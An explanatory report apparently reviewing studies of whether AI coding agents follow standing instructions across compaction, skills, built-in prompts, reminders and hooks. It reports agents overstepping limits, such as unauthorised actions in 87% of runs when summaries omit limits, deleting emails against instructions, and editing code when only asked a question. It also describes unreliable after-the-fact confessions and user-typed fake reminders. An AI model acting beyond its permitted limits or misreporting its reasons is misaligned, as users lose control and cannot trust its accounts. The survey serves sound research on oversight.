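The inbox agents sometimes disobeyed a restated rule, but in two other experiments putting the rule back was enough to get models to follow it. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave seven models a workplace rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later asked them to do something that would break it. Each model faced nine such tasks three times under each condition.

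| Condition | Requests on which the model broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Rule present in the full conversation | 0% |
| Conversation compacted | 30% |
| Rule never given | 47% |
| Conversation compacted, rule pinned | 0% |

To pin a rule, the harness bypasses the summary and copies the rule unchanged into the new context. This took about 47 tokens. In a separate test, three models with a pinned rule still completed 99% of similar requests that the rule allowed.

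Compaction mainly increased violations of rules that a model couldn't have guessed, which include most standing instructions. Violations rose by 50 points for arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number.

Chen also isolated the effect of the missing rule. One model, GLM-5.1, broke the rule in 60% of runs when given a summary without it, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs with summaries written by DeepSeek-V4, compared with 7% with its own. The model that acts on a bad summary also matters. Given DeepSeek's summaries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke the rule in 33% of runs and DeepSeek itself in 93%. Chen's conclusion that the summariser determines the outcome and the agent doesn't is therefore too strong.

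*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break limits because a conversation is summarised or because the summary omits those limits, using five models on simulated office and computing jobs. Agents took no unauthorised actions in 100 runs when the summary kept the limits on what they were allowed to do, but did so in 87% of runs when the researchers deliberately left the limits out. In a further ten kinds of job, restoring the original limits lowered the rate from 62% to zero. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

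These rates are much higher than those in the coding sessions because both experiments guaranteed an opportunity to break the rule. Chen explicitly requested the forbidden action, and Ying and colleagues made a forbidden action available at a critical moment. The experiments show what can happen when a rule is missing and a situation calls for it, but the real sessions suggest that such situations often don't arise.

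The inbox experiment differs from both in ways that could explain its 13%. Chen's models made one decision immediately after receiving the pinned rule. The inbox agent received its reminder once and then kept working, possibly through another 100,000 tokens of email, and could have deleted something at every step. An agent that had 20 such opportunities and obeyed the rule 99.3% of the time would still delete an email in about 13% of sessions. The inbox experiment also tested only one model, an older one.

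The rules also differed in what a model needs to know to follow them. It can check "never email anyone outside the company" against the recipient's address. To follow "don't act until I tell you to", it has to know whether the user has already given permission, and after compaction the summary may be the only record of that. Pinning the second rule preserves its wording, but the harness would also have to record whether the user has approved anything.

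## Measurements of whether agents open the skills they are given

A team can protect a procedure from compaction by storing it as a skill, because the file stays on disk whatever the summary leaves out. But the model then has to open the file at the right moment.

### How a model selects a skill

A file called SKILL.md holds a skill's name, description and procedure. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) explains that Claude Code loads a skill in stages. It loads the name and description, about 100 tokens, at the start of a session. The model reads the rest of the file only if it judges that a task matches the description, and it opens supporting documents only if the procedure points to them and the task needs them.

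Loading the full text of every skill at the start would use many tokens. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collected 83 skills for finding security flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The skills' SKILL.md files averaged 1,810 tokens, so loading all 83 would take about 150,000 tokens, compared with roughly 8,300 for just the names and descriptions.

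According to Anthropic, a skill's description "helps Claude decide when to load the skill". A model can therefore connect a request with a description that shares no words with it, or decide not to open a skill even though its description contains the right words. The online guide *Claude Code Skills Activation* describes the selection as keyword matching, which is a common misunderstanding.

Some systems use fixed rules to load advice. In *ReSkill* (2026), a research system, ordinary software checks the agent's last action against a text pattern. For example, advice on reading search results loads whenever the agent has just run a search. Claude Code's file-specific rules work in a similar way. Like hooks, such rules don't depend on the model's judgement, but they cover only the situations they were written for.

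People who write Claude Code skills can also turn off automatic selection, so that a skill loads only when a user calls it by name. Destefanis advises this for actions that the model should never start on its own.

### How often agents open a relevant skill

*SkillsBench* (2026) gave agents tasks and skills suited to each task. It ran about 261 trials with each combination of model and harness, and counted those in which the agent opened one of the task's own skills.

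| Model | Harness | Trials in which the agent opened a skill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 69.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenHands | 57.9% |

The rate at which agents opened skills varied widely by model, from 57.9% to 92.0% within OpenHands, an open-source harness. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were also tested in their makers' own harnesses, where their rates changed by only six or seven points. GPT-5.5 opened skills more often there than in OpenHands, while Opus 4.7 opened them less often.

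Gao and colleagues found much lower rates. They ran seven combinations of harness and model on 40 real auditing tasks containing 120 known vulnerabilities, with and without all 83 skills installed. The agents had no instructions to use the skills, and the team counted a skill as opened only if the agent read its full text.

| Harness and model | Audits in which the agent opened a skill | Different skills opened | Vulnerabilities found without and with skills installed |
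|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 40 of 40 | 27 | 79, 97 |
| Antigravity, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13 of 40 | 2 | 47, 50 |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.1 | 3 of 40 | 6 | 36, 41 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 of 40 | 2 | 34, 31 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 40 | 0 | 62, 64 |
| Codex, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 34, 32 |
| Claude Code, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 40 | 0 | 32, 29 |

GPT-5.5 benefited from the skills it opened. In two repeats of the experiment, it again found many more vulnerabilities with skills installed than without (95 versus 79, and 100 versus 78). In one audit it started with a general auditing skill, then opened others on bridges, tokens, arithmetic and proxies as it reached the code each one covered. The other changes in the table are probably mostly chance, since Opus 4.8 found two more vulnerabilities with skills installed even though it opened none of them.

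Gao and colleagues conclude that the model drives selection and the harness has limited impact. The claim about the model is well supported, because GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behaved in opposite ways in the same harness. The claim about the harness rests on DeepSeek alone, which opened almost no skills in any of the three harnesses. That comparison would miss a harness's effect on a model that opens skills more readily. The two pairs in SkillsBench are better evidence that the harness matters less.

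The researchers attribute the difference between models to capability, but this doesn't fit Opus 4.8, which found more vulnerabilities without skills than any other model except GPT-5.5, yet never opened a skill. In SkillsBench, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 Pro opened skills in most trials. SkillsBench used a different harness, but it also used different skills, which came with the particular task. The auditing skills mostly offered general guidance on a job the models could attempt without help. An invocation rate therefore depends on the combination of model, task and skills, and a rate from one setting may be far off in another.

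Software companies' own tests also vary. Vercel packaged the documentation for its web framework Next.js as a skill, and reports in *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* that agents did not open it in 56% of cases. According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, agents succeeded at most 79% of the time with the skill and 100% of the time with a compressed version of the documentation in AGENTS.md, which the harness always loads. Codeminer42's *Stop putting best practices in skills* reports that Claude Code opened skills 6% to 66% of the time in multi-turn conversations, and recommends keeping general guidelines in CLAUDE.md.

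That advice makes sense for any rule that applies to every task, because staged loading saves nothing for such a rule and adds a chance of failure. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) loaded the full text of its skills into the system prompt because they contained rules for all coding tasks.

### Why an agent passes over a relevant skill

A vague description gives the model little information for choosing a skill. Destefanis contrasts "Handles releases" with a description that names the job (drafting release notes from merged changes) and says when to use the skill, such as when updating a changelog. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 26.4% of skills sampled from public GitHub projects had no description to select them by. Of Gao and colleagues' 83 auditing skills, 20 didn't specify when they applied,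 and another 18 were meant to be always on, although a skill can't load itself.

Vague descriptions can also make an agent open too much. *SkillSeam* (2026) replaced descriptions that stated observable yes-or-no conditions with bland ones. The number of tasks with conflicts over which skill to use rose from 3 of 32 to 30 of 32, and the average amount of skill text loaded rose from 552 to 2,061 tokens. Accuracy fell by only 3.1 percentage points, so a test that scored only the finished work would barely have shown the problem.

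A user may also ask for a job in words that the skill's description doesn't contain. Someone who asks "what's different since March?" may need the release-notes skill without mentioning releases, notes or versions. A model can often make this connection, but TriggerBench suggests that it becomes harder in a long conversation when the request and the description share no words. The skill's procedure might contain the user's words, but the model can't see it before opening the skill. Lee and colleagues cite a test on 80,000 skills in which hiding the procedures lowered the accuracy of search software by 37 to 44 percentage points. Because the test used search software rather than an agent reading a list, it shows how much information descriptions leave out, but only indirectly how often an agent would miss a skill.

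When skills overlap, the agent may open the wrong one. *Skill++* (2026) studied errors that appear when someone adds new skills to a collection. Sometimes a new skill replaced the right one, as when a general guide to charts took the place of guides to two specific charting tools. Other times, unrelated new skills filled the available places. The paper also checked 85 of the new skills that had been selected and found that 18 had inaccurate descriptions, all of which overstated what the procedure did. *SkillCoach* (2026) gives the example of automation scripts whose conditions for use differ only by a small business constraint.

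The remaining explanation is that the model predicts it can do the task without the skill, which may be correct. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review, describes a system that decides separately whether a skill is relevant and whether it is worth loading. The system loaded a skill in only 31.5% of cases, and its accuracy was 83.8%, the same as when the best match was always loaded.

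Benchmarks usually check only the finished work, so accuracy is the wrong measure for a standing instruction. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* distinguishes skills that help Claude do something it can't do reliably from skills that record how a team wants a job done, where Claude can already do each part. A testing routine or a release checklist is usually of the second type, which a model has the least apparent reason to open.

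### Opening too many skills, or misapplying one

*Demystifying Agent Skills* (Jiang, Huang et al., 2026) compared matched runs of the same task with and without a skill distilled from earlier attempts. A language model classified each run, and judged that the agent had misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10.0% of the 528 runs with a skill. Often the guidance was plausible, but the agent followed it mechanically or overlooked a condition.

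A broader category, which also covers runs constrained by outside limits, accounted for 78 of the 528 runs with a skill and 19 of the 528 without one. This comparison is uneven because an agent without a skill has no guidance to misapply. Skills reduced failures in carrying out and checking the work, such as errors in setting up software, from 197 runs to 124. The overall success rate was 61.9% with skills and 59.1% without.

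In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied the number of skills available for SkillsBench tasks. They measured precision, the share of the skills an agent opened that were right for the task.

| | 5 skills available | 100 skills available |
|---|---|---|
| Precision while working, GPT-5.4 in Codex | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Precision while working, Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 16.9% | 0.7% |
| Precision when asked only to choose, average | 70.0% | 63.7% |
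| Tasks completed, average | 36.4% | 39.3% |

Opening all 100 skills to find the right one would give a precision of 1%, so Gemini was hardly selecting at all. With 100 skills available, the agents still opened between 54% and 74% of the right ones, depending on the agent and the mix of skills, but they also opened wrong ones.

The same agents chose much better when asked only to pick useful skills, without doing the task. As with TriggerBench's recall questions, models do better when asked directly than when they have to decide during other work. Even then, the agents' precision with 100 skills available was 43.7% if the other skills resembled the right one and 77.8% if they didn't.

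Task completion hardly changed as precision fell sharply, perhaps because a related skill often helps too. The wrong skills still fill the context with instructions for other jobs. If one of them contains an action, such as publishing a release, opening it by mistake could do much more harm than wasting tokens. SkillCoach therefore scores an agent separately on choosing a skill when one fits and on holding back when none does. An agent that opened every skill would get a perfect score on a simple invocation rate.

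### Rewriting the description

Anthropic's skill-creator, a tool for writing and testing skills, compares a skill's description with sample requests and suggests edits. The company warns that overly broad descriptions cause false triggers and overly narrow ones never fire. Anthropic reports that the tool improved triggering on five of six public skills for creating documents, but does not give the triggering rates before or after.

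An often-cited test of about 650 trials comes from a February 2026 Medium post by Ivan Seleznov, according to mcp.directory's *Why Your Claude Skill Won't Activate (2026)*. Seleznov used three skills, three versions of each description, four setups and 18 requests, with three repetitions. When the description began "ALWAYS invoke this skill when…", Claude opened the skill every time in the basic setup. besthub.dev's *Why Claude Code Skills Fail to Activate*, summarising what appears to be the same test, reports that Claude opened the skill 77% of the time with the more usual "Use when…". That rate fell to 37% when Seleznov added hooks. The besthub.dev article also reports that filling in a keywords field made no measurable difference.

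These are second-hand accounts of one developer's test on three skills. The design implies 54 trials for each combination of wording and setup. Even if the trials were independent, 54 successes in a row would be consistent with a true rate of about 95%. A high rate on requests that need the skill also doesn't show whether "ALWAYS" makes the model open the skill unnecessarily, or whether the wording would still work if every skill in a large collection used it.

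*SKILLAXE* (Gautam, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2026) adds exclusions to skill descriptions to prevent false triggers, such as an instruction not to use a spreadsheet skill for chart images without spreadsheets. The paper found that people almost never include exclusions in the descriptions they write. After the paper's system rewrote the skills, the right description was the closest match for 17 of 23 tasks, up from 13 for the human-written versions.

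The matching there used embedding similarity, which isn't how an agent chooses from a list. Gautam and colleagues tested a working agent, an Excel assistant, on 50 new tasks. It opened a skill on 35.8% of requests when given 22 refined skills and on 20.0% when given 69 unrefined ones. The refined set was also smaller and its skills were broader, so the wording may not explain the increase. The assistant passed 16% of the tasks with no skills and 52% with either set, so the extra openings didn't raise the pass rate. Some of them may have been false triggers.

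In the only direct test of exclusions, SkillSeam added "not for" labels to an unorganised collection of skills, and accuracy fell from 91.0% to 85.7%. SkillSeam notes that such a label describes a boundary but doesn't make the condition for using the skill any easier to observe. Its evidence is stronger for stating that condition in terms the model can check against the request, such as "use when the user asks for a commit message".

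### The planned Skill Roulette study

Even a fairly good invocation rate may be too low when a job depends on several skills. If an agent opens each of four relevant skills 60% of the time, and the four decisions are independent, it opens all four in about 13% of jobs (0.6⁴). At 50% each, the figure is about 6%. Lee and colleagues use this calculation to motivate Skill Roulette, but note that the decisions may depend on one another and that an agent might recover after failing to open a skill.

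Researchers have published the design of one study but no results. They plan 20,400 trials on a small web server, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each running in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi. Each trial starts from a fresh copy of the project, and the main outcome is whether the agent opens the relevant skill. The researchers will repeat identical trials to estimate how often this happens, which they couldn't do with a single run per task.

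Before the main experiments, Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code must open each of four clearly relevant skills in all 60 trials. If it doesn't, the researchers will check the task and the skill for problems and revise them. Sixty successes in 60 trials would put the true rate above 95% with reasonable confidence. This requirement gives the experiments a clear baseline, but it also makes the baseline rates unrepresentative of ordinary projects.

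The researchers will then vary one or two features at a time. They will remove detail from the name and description, replace unrelated skills with near-duplicates, and change the number of available skills from 1 to 140. Some trials will include the instruction "Do not use skills or tools for this if you can do it yourself", placed anywhere from a code comment to the system prompt. Others will tell the agent that it must use available skills, including when none is relevant, to measure how many false triggers this causes. The researchers will also combine four tasks in one request and count how often the agent opens all four skills, to test the 13% calculation's assumption of independence.

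One planned experiment tests a situation similar to the rule about running tests after an edit. The agent has to add a feature, and the request doesn't mention tests. The researchers will compare how often the agent runs the project's tests with and without a testing skill installed, including when it doesn't open the skill. This could show whether a skill's description alone changes what an agent does.

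Most conditions have only ten trials for each task, model and harness. The difference between two such conditions must be at least 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 25 points around a rate of 50%, the study would detect it less than a fifth of the time. The study is therefore better suited to finding large effects than to ruling out moderate ones.

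## Observations of deployed assistants and accounts from users and makers

In an experiment, researchers choose the instruction and usually know what else is in the context. Users of a commercial assistant write their own instructions but see little of the other text the product sends to the model.

Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, recorded that text for 1,886 releases of five coding agents. They ran each release in an empty folder with the same short prompt and intercepted the agent's first request to its main model. They call everything the agent adds to the prompt the "instruction stack", which is mostly instruction text and tool definitions. A tool definition names a tool, describes what it does, and lists the inputs it accepts.

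| Agent | Releases captured | Change in request size, first to latest release | Tool definitions as a share of the latest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 493 | 2.3 times as large | 77.4% |
| Codex | 174 | 7.8 times as large | 40.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 192 | 1.4 times as large | 18.9% |
| Qwen Code | 120 | 4.5 times as large | 72.3% |
| OpenCode | 907 | Almost a quarter smaller | 63.2% |

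Claude Code's latest request contained 74,078 characters, of which the system prompt made up 13%. The description of the Workflow tool was longer than all the instruction text. That description includes a standing instruction, absent from the system prompt, to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together.

### Built-in rules that compete with the user's

When a user's instruction file is added to the model's context, the context already contains rules on the same subjects. In 186 of the 493 Claude Code releases, the built-in text included a rule against code comments unless the user asked for them. From release 2.1.154 onwards, the rule was to match the amount of commenting in the existing code.

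In McMillan's experiment, the agent had to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked", but it would also have received its release's own policy on comments. If that policy was to match the existing code, it could help explain why compliance was lowest on the task that mainly involved changing functions that lacked the comment. Paixão and colleagues didn't test how any of this text affects behaviour.

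All but one of the Claude Code releases also told the model to credit Claude as a co-author when it commits code. Anthropic advises users who have commit rules in their own files to turn off the built-in ones. A user who doesn't know about the built-in rule would see only that the agent ignored an instruction.

The recorded requests also show that a message's label doesn't reliably identify who wrote it. Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled as the user's. Both sometimes insert the reply "Got it. Thanks for the context!" and label it as the model's, though the model never produced it. An acknowledgement in a conversation log is therefore not always evidence that the model processed the instruction.

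### How instructions accumulate

Agent makers remove instructions nearly as often as they add them. Across all the updates, Paixão and colleagues counted 3,108 additions and 2,751 removals, each about a sentence long. Most updates changed nothing, and half of each agent's edits came from five to ten updates. One Claude Code release replaced 18 tool definitions with a single search tool, which cut the request from 77,601 characters to 20,380. The next release restored the definitions a day later. A compliance rate measured on one release may therefore not hold for the next, even with the same model.

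Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions in developers' own instruction files through the histories of 1,867 code projects. The average file's instruction count more than tripled over its lifetime, and the median file ended with 39 instructions.

Anthropic's statement that "nothing gets deleted" from shared instruction files slightly exaggerates. About half of the instructions Chakrabarti traced eventually disappeared, two thirds of them in rewrites that removed at least 75% of a file at once. Maintainers individually deleted only about 16% of all the traced instructions. In 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite, the number of instructions grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite and 4.8% after it.

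Chakrabarti's explanation is that maintainers forget why an instruction is there. Adding one is easy, but deleting one might bring back the problem it was meant to prevent. Testing deletions one at a time isn't fully reliable either. If two instructions prevent the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other is present, and deleting both causes the mistake. Ruling this out completely would mean testing every combination, which for 39 instructions is about 550 billion. (Nobody needs that much certainty to tidy a file, but the calculation shows why testing doesn't easily replace knowing the reason.)

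The data fit this explanation fairly well. The older an instruction was, the less likely a maintainer was to delete it, and people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. Stale instructions should instead become more likely to be deleted over time. Chakrabarti acknowledges that these patterns are correlations.

In a follow-up experiment, language models maintained a set of instructions for 51 rounds, using feedback on which hidden requirements another model had failed to meet. When the models had no notes on why each instruction was there, the sets ended at about three times the size of a reference version, compared with 1.4% larger when they had such notes. Both versions met 44.0% of the requirements, so the extra instructions did not measurably reduce compliance. That agrees with McMillan's finding on file length, although these sets were far shorter than a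 typical CLAUDE.md. Chakrabarti reports that pruning real projects' files improved instruction-following by 17.7% in a small test.

Claude Code removes HTML comments from CLAUDE.md before sending the file to the model, so a maintainer can record the reason for a rule in them without using any of the model's context. Only 0.9% of the instructions Chakrabarti studied recorded a reason.

### How many projects have instruction files

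Díaz, Pérez and Gil-Borrás (2026), in *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering*, estimated how common written guidance is in projects where agents work. They analysed a sample of 5,435 projects, drawn from 116,211 on the code-hosting site GitHub in which an agent had submitted a pull request (a proposed set of changes).

The study uses "harness" for a team's written practices, not for the software around a model. Its list of these practices includes instruction files, specifications, records of design decisions, pull request templates, and files that assign reviewers. The list doesn't include hooks, so the study doesn't estimate how many teams use external triggers.

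An estimated 21.7% of the projects had at least one of these, and 16.2% had an instruction file. Among projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, the figures were 65.3% and 51.2%. The true rates could be higher, because the search covered only standard file names. But they could be lower among agent users in general, because every project in the sample had agent activity before August 2025, and early users of agents may also adopt instruction files early.

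Other counts vary widely because they sample different projects. *Harness Engineering for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (2026) found instruction files in 90.6% of 2,853 projects, but its sample appears to consist of projects that had already configured an AI tool. A follow-up, *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026), found configuration files in 4,738 of 40,585 actively maintained projects, or about 12%.

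Díaz and colleagues also read the instruction files of 150 projects. Files in 140 projects contained at least one firm rule, and files in 100 required evidence, such as test results, with a change. Only 15 projects told the agent when to stop and ask a person. Instructions like "delete nothing until I approve" therefore seem much rarer in these files than coding conventions. They may be more common in chat, where they can be lost when the conversation is summarized. The researchers deliberately included many less popular projects, so these counts don't estimate rates for all projects with instruction files.

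The study measured whether instruction files were present, not their effect. Of the agents' pull requests in popular projects, 55.7% belonged to a project that had an instruction file by August 2026, but only 26.4% were submitted when the file already existed. A researcher who used the quality of past pull requests to judge today's files would therefore credit many files with work done before they were written.

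### What makers say about their own products

Makers' documentation is useful evidence of how a product works but weaker evidence of how often it fails, because it rarely includes measurements.

An Anthropic troubleshooting guide says that when Claude ignores an instruction, the cause is "usually" that the file containing it didn't load, loaded from an unexpected place, or was overridden by another file. The guide says that if the file did load, the problem is likely how the instruction is written.

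The guide gives no figures. "Usually" may be true of the problems users bring to Anthropic, but it doesn't cover every failure. In McMillan's experiment, the file loaded and the rule was specific, yet Claude still broke it about a third of the time. The guide also assumes users can fix a persistent failure by rewriting the instructions, although McMillan's changes to length and position had no clear effect. Like Anthropic's other advice, it recommends permissions or hooks where users need "a guarantee instead of guidance".

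Although Anthropic warns about CLAUDE.md growing, its documentation tells users to add to the file when Claude makes the same mistake twice, when a code review finds something Claude should have known, or when they notice they are repeating a correction. Anthropic separately tells users to review the file for outdated rules and offers a command that looks for them.

Google's developers recorded Gemini CLI doing more than it was asked in the project's public history. The title of one pull request begins "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question". The developers tried to correct the problem by adding text to the agent's instructions, but the pull request doesn't show whether the new text worked.

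Such corrections are common. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the four open-source agents to 496 pull requests and other sets of commits. Of the 236 that directly explained why the instructions had changed, 62% cited the model's behaviour. Only 13 of the 496 mentioned safety or security, though developers may have had safety in mind without writing it down.

### Instructions that the model saves for itself

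Several products let the model write its own standing instructions. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of coding agents' source code, Cline and Gemini CLI give the model a tool for adding rules to a file that later sessions load. Codex uses a separate process that extracts memories from past sessions and combines them.

Anthropic says that if a user tells Claude Code "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the instruction to "auto memory" rather than CLAUDE.md, unless the user asks for that file. Auto memory has an index, MEMORY.md, and separate files for individual memories. The harness loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index when a session starts. The model has to choose to open the other files, so auto memory can turn an instruction into something like a skill.

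A user may therefore believe that an instruction is always in the context when the model has only a line about it, or nothing if that line comes after the cutoff. The harness uses an external trigger to address the cutoff problem. It checks the size of the index whenever the model writes to it. If the index is close to the limit, the harness reminds the model to shorten it. If the index is over the limit, the harness returns an error with an instruction to rewrite it.

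### The long-conversation reminder

Paixão and colleagues captured only first requests, so their data can't show which reminders appear later in a session. The unofficial analysis *Context Compaction* counts 50 kinds of text that Claude Code can insert mid-conversation, but it is a weak source for the exact number.

Anthropic's *System Prompts*, in the April 2026 version for Claude Opus 4.7, lists six reminders and warnings that the company may add to a conversation in its chat products. Anthropic adds one of them, the long_conversation_reminder, to the end of the user's message "to help Claude remember its instructions over long conversations". *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), written by the makers of the coding agent OpenDev, gives much the same reason for OpenDev's reminders, which is that attention drifts away from the system prompt as a session grows.

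This shows that Anthropic considered drift enough of a problem to add text to counter it. The published prompt doesn't include the conversation length at which the reminder appears, or any test of whether the reminder makes Claude follow its instructions better.

Some users objected strongly. UX Magazine describes productive conversations in which Claude became more critical of the user after the reminder appeared in its visible reasoning. One user complained that every long conversation turned into a discussion of the reminders. The article calls this "complete product failure", but it relies on complaints and doesn't establish how many long conversations were affected. The change in tone could also have had other causes, since the reminder appears only in conversations that are already long.

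The complaints do suggest a plausible drawback of reminders that depend on length alone. A reminder triggered by a file edit arrives when a rule about edits applies, but one triggered by conversation length may arrive when none of its instructions is relevant. Under the system prompt, Claude should continue normally in that case, so the model has to judge whether each instruction applies. In Xiang's experiment, boosting attention to an instruction had a similar side effect, making a model more likely to talk about the instruction itself.

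A reminder in the user's message is also harder to authenticate, because users can type text that claims to come from Anthropic. The system prompt therefore tells Claude to be cautious about such text if it encourages behaviour that conflicts with Claude's values, and states that Anthropic will never send a reminder that loosens Claude's restrictions. A fake reminder to be stricter could still look the same as a real one.

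It is hard to tell from published prompts whether newer models still receive this reminder. According to a later version of Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the company publishes only one version of the core prompt for current models, which is used in some chats with web search turned off. Other versions might include the reminder even if that one doesn't.

### What an incident can show

An email deletion prompted Wang and colleagues to reconstruct the incident in an inbox experiment. Agents deleted emails much more often when the summary had lost the user's instruction to wait, but some did so even after the researchers restated it. The original deletion alone therefore doesn't show whether the instruction was missing. To check, an investigator would need the summary and messages that the agent received.

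The same problem affects complaints that an agent "read" an instruction file and then ignored it. In Claude Code, a hook can record each instruction file as it loads and why it loaded, which shows whether the file reached the model. If it did, the instruction may have had too little influence, the agent may not have recognised that it applied, or a competing demand may have taken priority. The agent's written reasoning sometimes shows that it recognised that the instruction applied, but if the reasoning never mentions the instruction, any of the three could be the cause.

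The Gemini CLI pull request is a little more informative about the kind of failure, because the model received a question and the agent responded with edits. The model may have misread the question as a request for changes, or it may have followed a built-in instruction to be proactive. The title alone doesn't show which happened.

Collections of incidents also can't be used to estimate compliance rates, because people report an agent that deletes their files but not one that runs the tests as instructed. Suppose one product has a million occasions to follow an instruction and complies 99% of the time, while another has 100,000 and complies 95% of the time. The first fails 10,000 times and the second 5,000. If users report the same share of failures for both, the more reliable product receives twice as many reports.

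People are also more likely to report an obvious, damaging failure, such as a deletion, than a skipped test, which may go unnoticed if the code works. A public collection of reports could therefore make it seem that agents mostly break prohibitions, even if they more often omit required steps. Studies of complete sessions, such as Salle and colleagues' study of 44 Claude Code sessions, avoid much of this bias because they also count the times the agent complied.

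### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

After an incident, users often ask the agent why it ignored a rule, and the agent may reply that it saw the rule and chose to proceed. The model generates this apparent confession from the conversation so far, with no record of how much attention it gave the rule when it acted. If the transcript contains a rule and a violation, "I ignored the rule" is a natural continuation whatever the cause was.

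The user's question can also restore the missing instruction. If a user writes "I told you not to delete anything", the instruction is back in the context, even if a summary had removed it earlier. The agent can then repeat it and apologise for breaking it, which looks to the user like proof that the agent had the instruction all along.

An agent's promise to do better is also unreliable. McMillan's agent left out many of the required comments even in sessions where it had explicitly acknowledged the rule.

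A model's reports about what is in its current context can be more useful, because someone can check them against other records. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* that the published prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 no longer mentioned a tool for ending conversations. When he asked the model about the tool, it described detailed rules for it and said they came from separate blocks of text that Anthropic adds depending on which features are on. Willison concluded that important parts of the prompt remain unpublished. Anthropic says that it publishes only one version of the core prompt, which supports his conclusion in general but doesn't confirm the particular rules Claude described.

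When Willison set up automatic summaries of changes to Claude's prompts, he used an OpenAI model because he didn't trust Claude to summarise instructions that might be influencing its answer.

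## How external triggers work and what they can guarantee

Developers who can't rely on a coding agent to follow a rule usually use a hook. A hook consists of an event, a matching condition, a program called the handler, and a result that the handler returns to the harness.

### A hook step by step

Pocock's *How To Use Claude Code Hooks To Enforce The Right CLI* gives a hook that keeps Claude Code from using npm in a project that uses pnpm, a similar tool for installing packages. For example, if the model outputs a tool call to run `npm install react` in the shell, the hook blocks the command.

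Claude Code's PreToolUse event fires just before a tool call runs. The hook matches calls to the shell tool, Bash, so the harness starts the handler, a short script, and passes it a description of this call, including the command. Because the command begins with "npm", the script prints a message to use pnpm and ends with exit code 2 (the number a program returns when it finishes). The harness drops the call and adds the message to the context, and the model will probably try again with pnpm.

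Code 2 is the only exit code that blocks an action. According to Anthropic, code 0 means that the hook does not block the action, and after any other code the action goes ahead with an error notice. A hook can also return a structured answer to deny the call, allow it, or ask the user. A denial holds even if the user has switched off permission prompts, but an approval can't override a rule in the settings that forbids the call.

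When several hooks match the same event, Claude Code runs them all in parallel and applies the most restrictive result, so a hook that blocks an action doesn't stop the other hooks from running. If one hook posts a deployment announcement to the team's chat and another blocks the deployment, the announcement still goes out.

### Events in a session

OpenAI's Codex has a very similar system and uses the same names for the main events.

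| Moment | Event in both products | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| A session starts | SessionStart | Add text about the project |
| The user sends a message | UserPromptSubmit | Check the message or add text to it |
| Before a tool call | PreToolUse | Refuse the call |
| After a tool call | PostToolUse | Run a command or report a problem |
| Before compaction | PreCompact | Save a copy of the conversation |
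| The model finishes responding | Stop | Send the model back to work |

A hook that runs after a tool call can't undo it, so an instruction like "delete nothing until I approve" needs a hook that runs before the call. A hook that runs after the call is needed for instructions like "run the tests after every edit".

To restore an instruction after compaction, Anthropic's guide recommends a SessionStart hook that runs only after compaction, because the harness adds whatever the hook prints to the new context. A hook that saves the conversation before compaction isn't enough because, according to Anthropic, Claude wouldn't know which file held the saved copy. Codex also has an event after compaction, called PostCompact.

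Claude Code's Stop event fires whenever the model finishes responding, including when it has stopped to ask the user a question. A hook that blocks the agent from stopping until the tests pass could therefore make it continue without the user's answer.

Anthropic and OpenAI differ in how they handle trust in hooks. Anthropic's *Claude Code power user customization* explains that a hook runs with the user's permissions, so a malicious hook could do anything the user can. OpenAI requires users to review and trust command hooks before Codex will run them, unless an administrator manages the hooks. Claude Code and Codex both start all matching hooks at once, so one hook can't prevent another from starting.

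Other agents offer similar events. Hugging Face's *Context Course documentation* compares Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Pi, and lists the most events for Claude Code. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes a personal agent with an event for sending a message, so a hook could check an email's recipient before the agent sends it.

### Triggers fired by a clock

An instruction such as "check the build every ten minutes" needs a clock, because none of these events helps when the agent is idle. Operating systems have long included schedulers that start programs at set times. A scheduled job can check the build itself or start the agent and prompt it to check. If the job does the check, it needs to call the model only when the build has failed.

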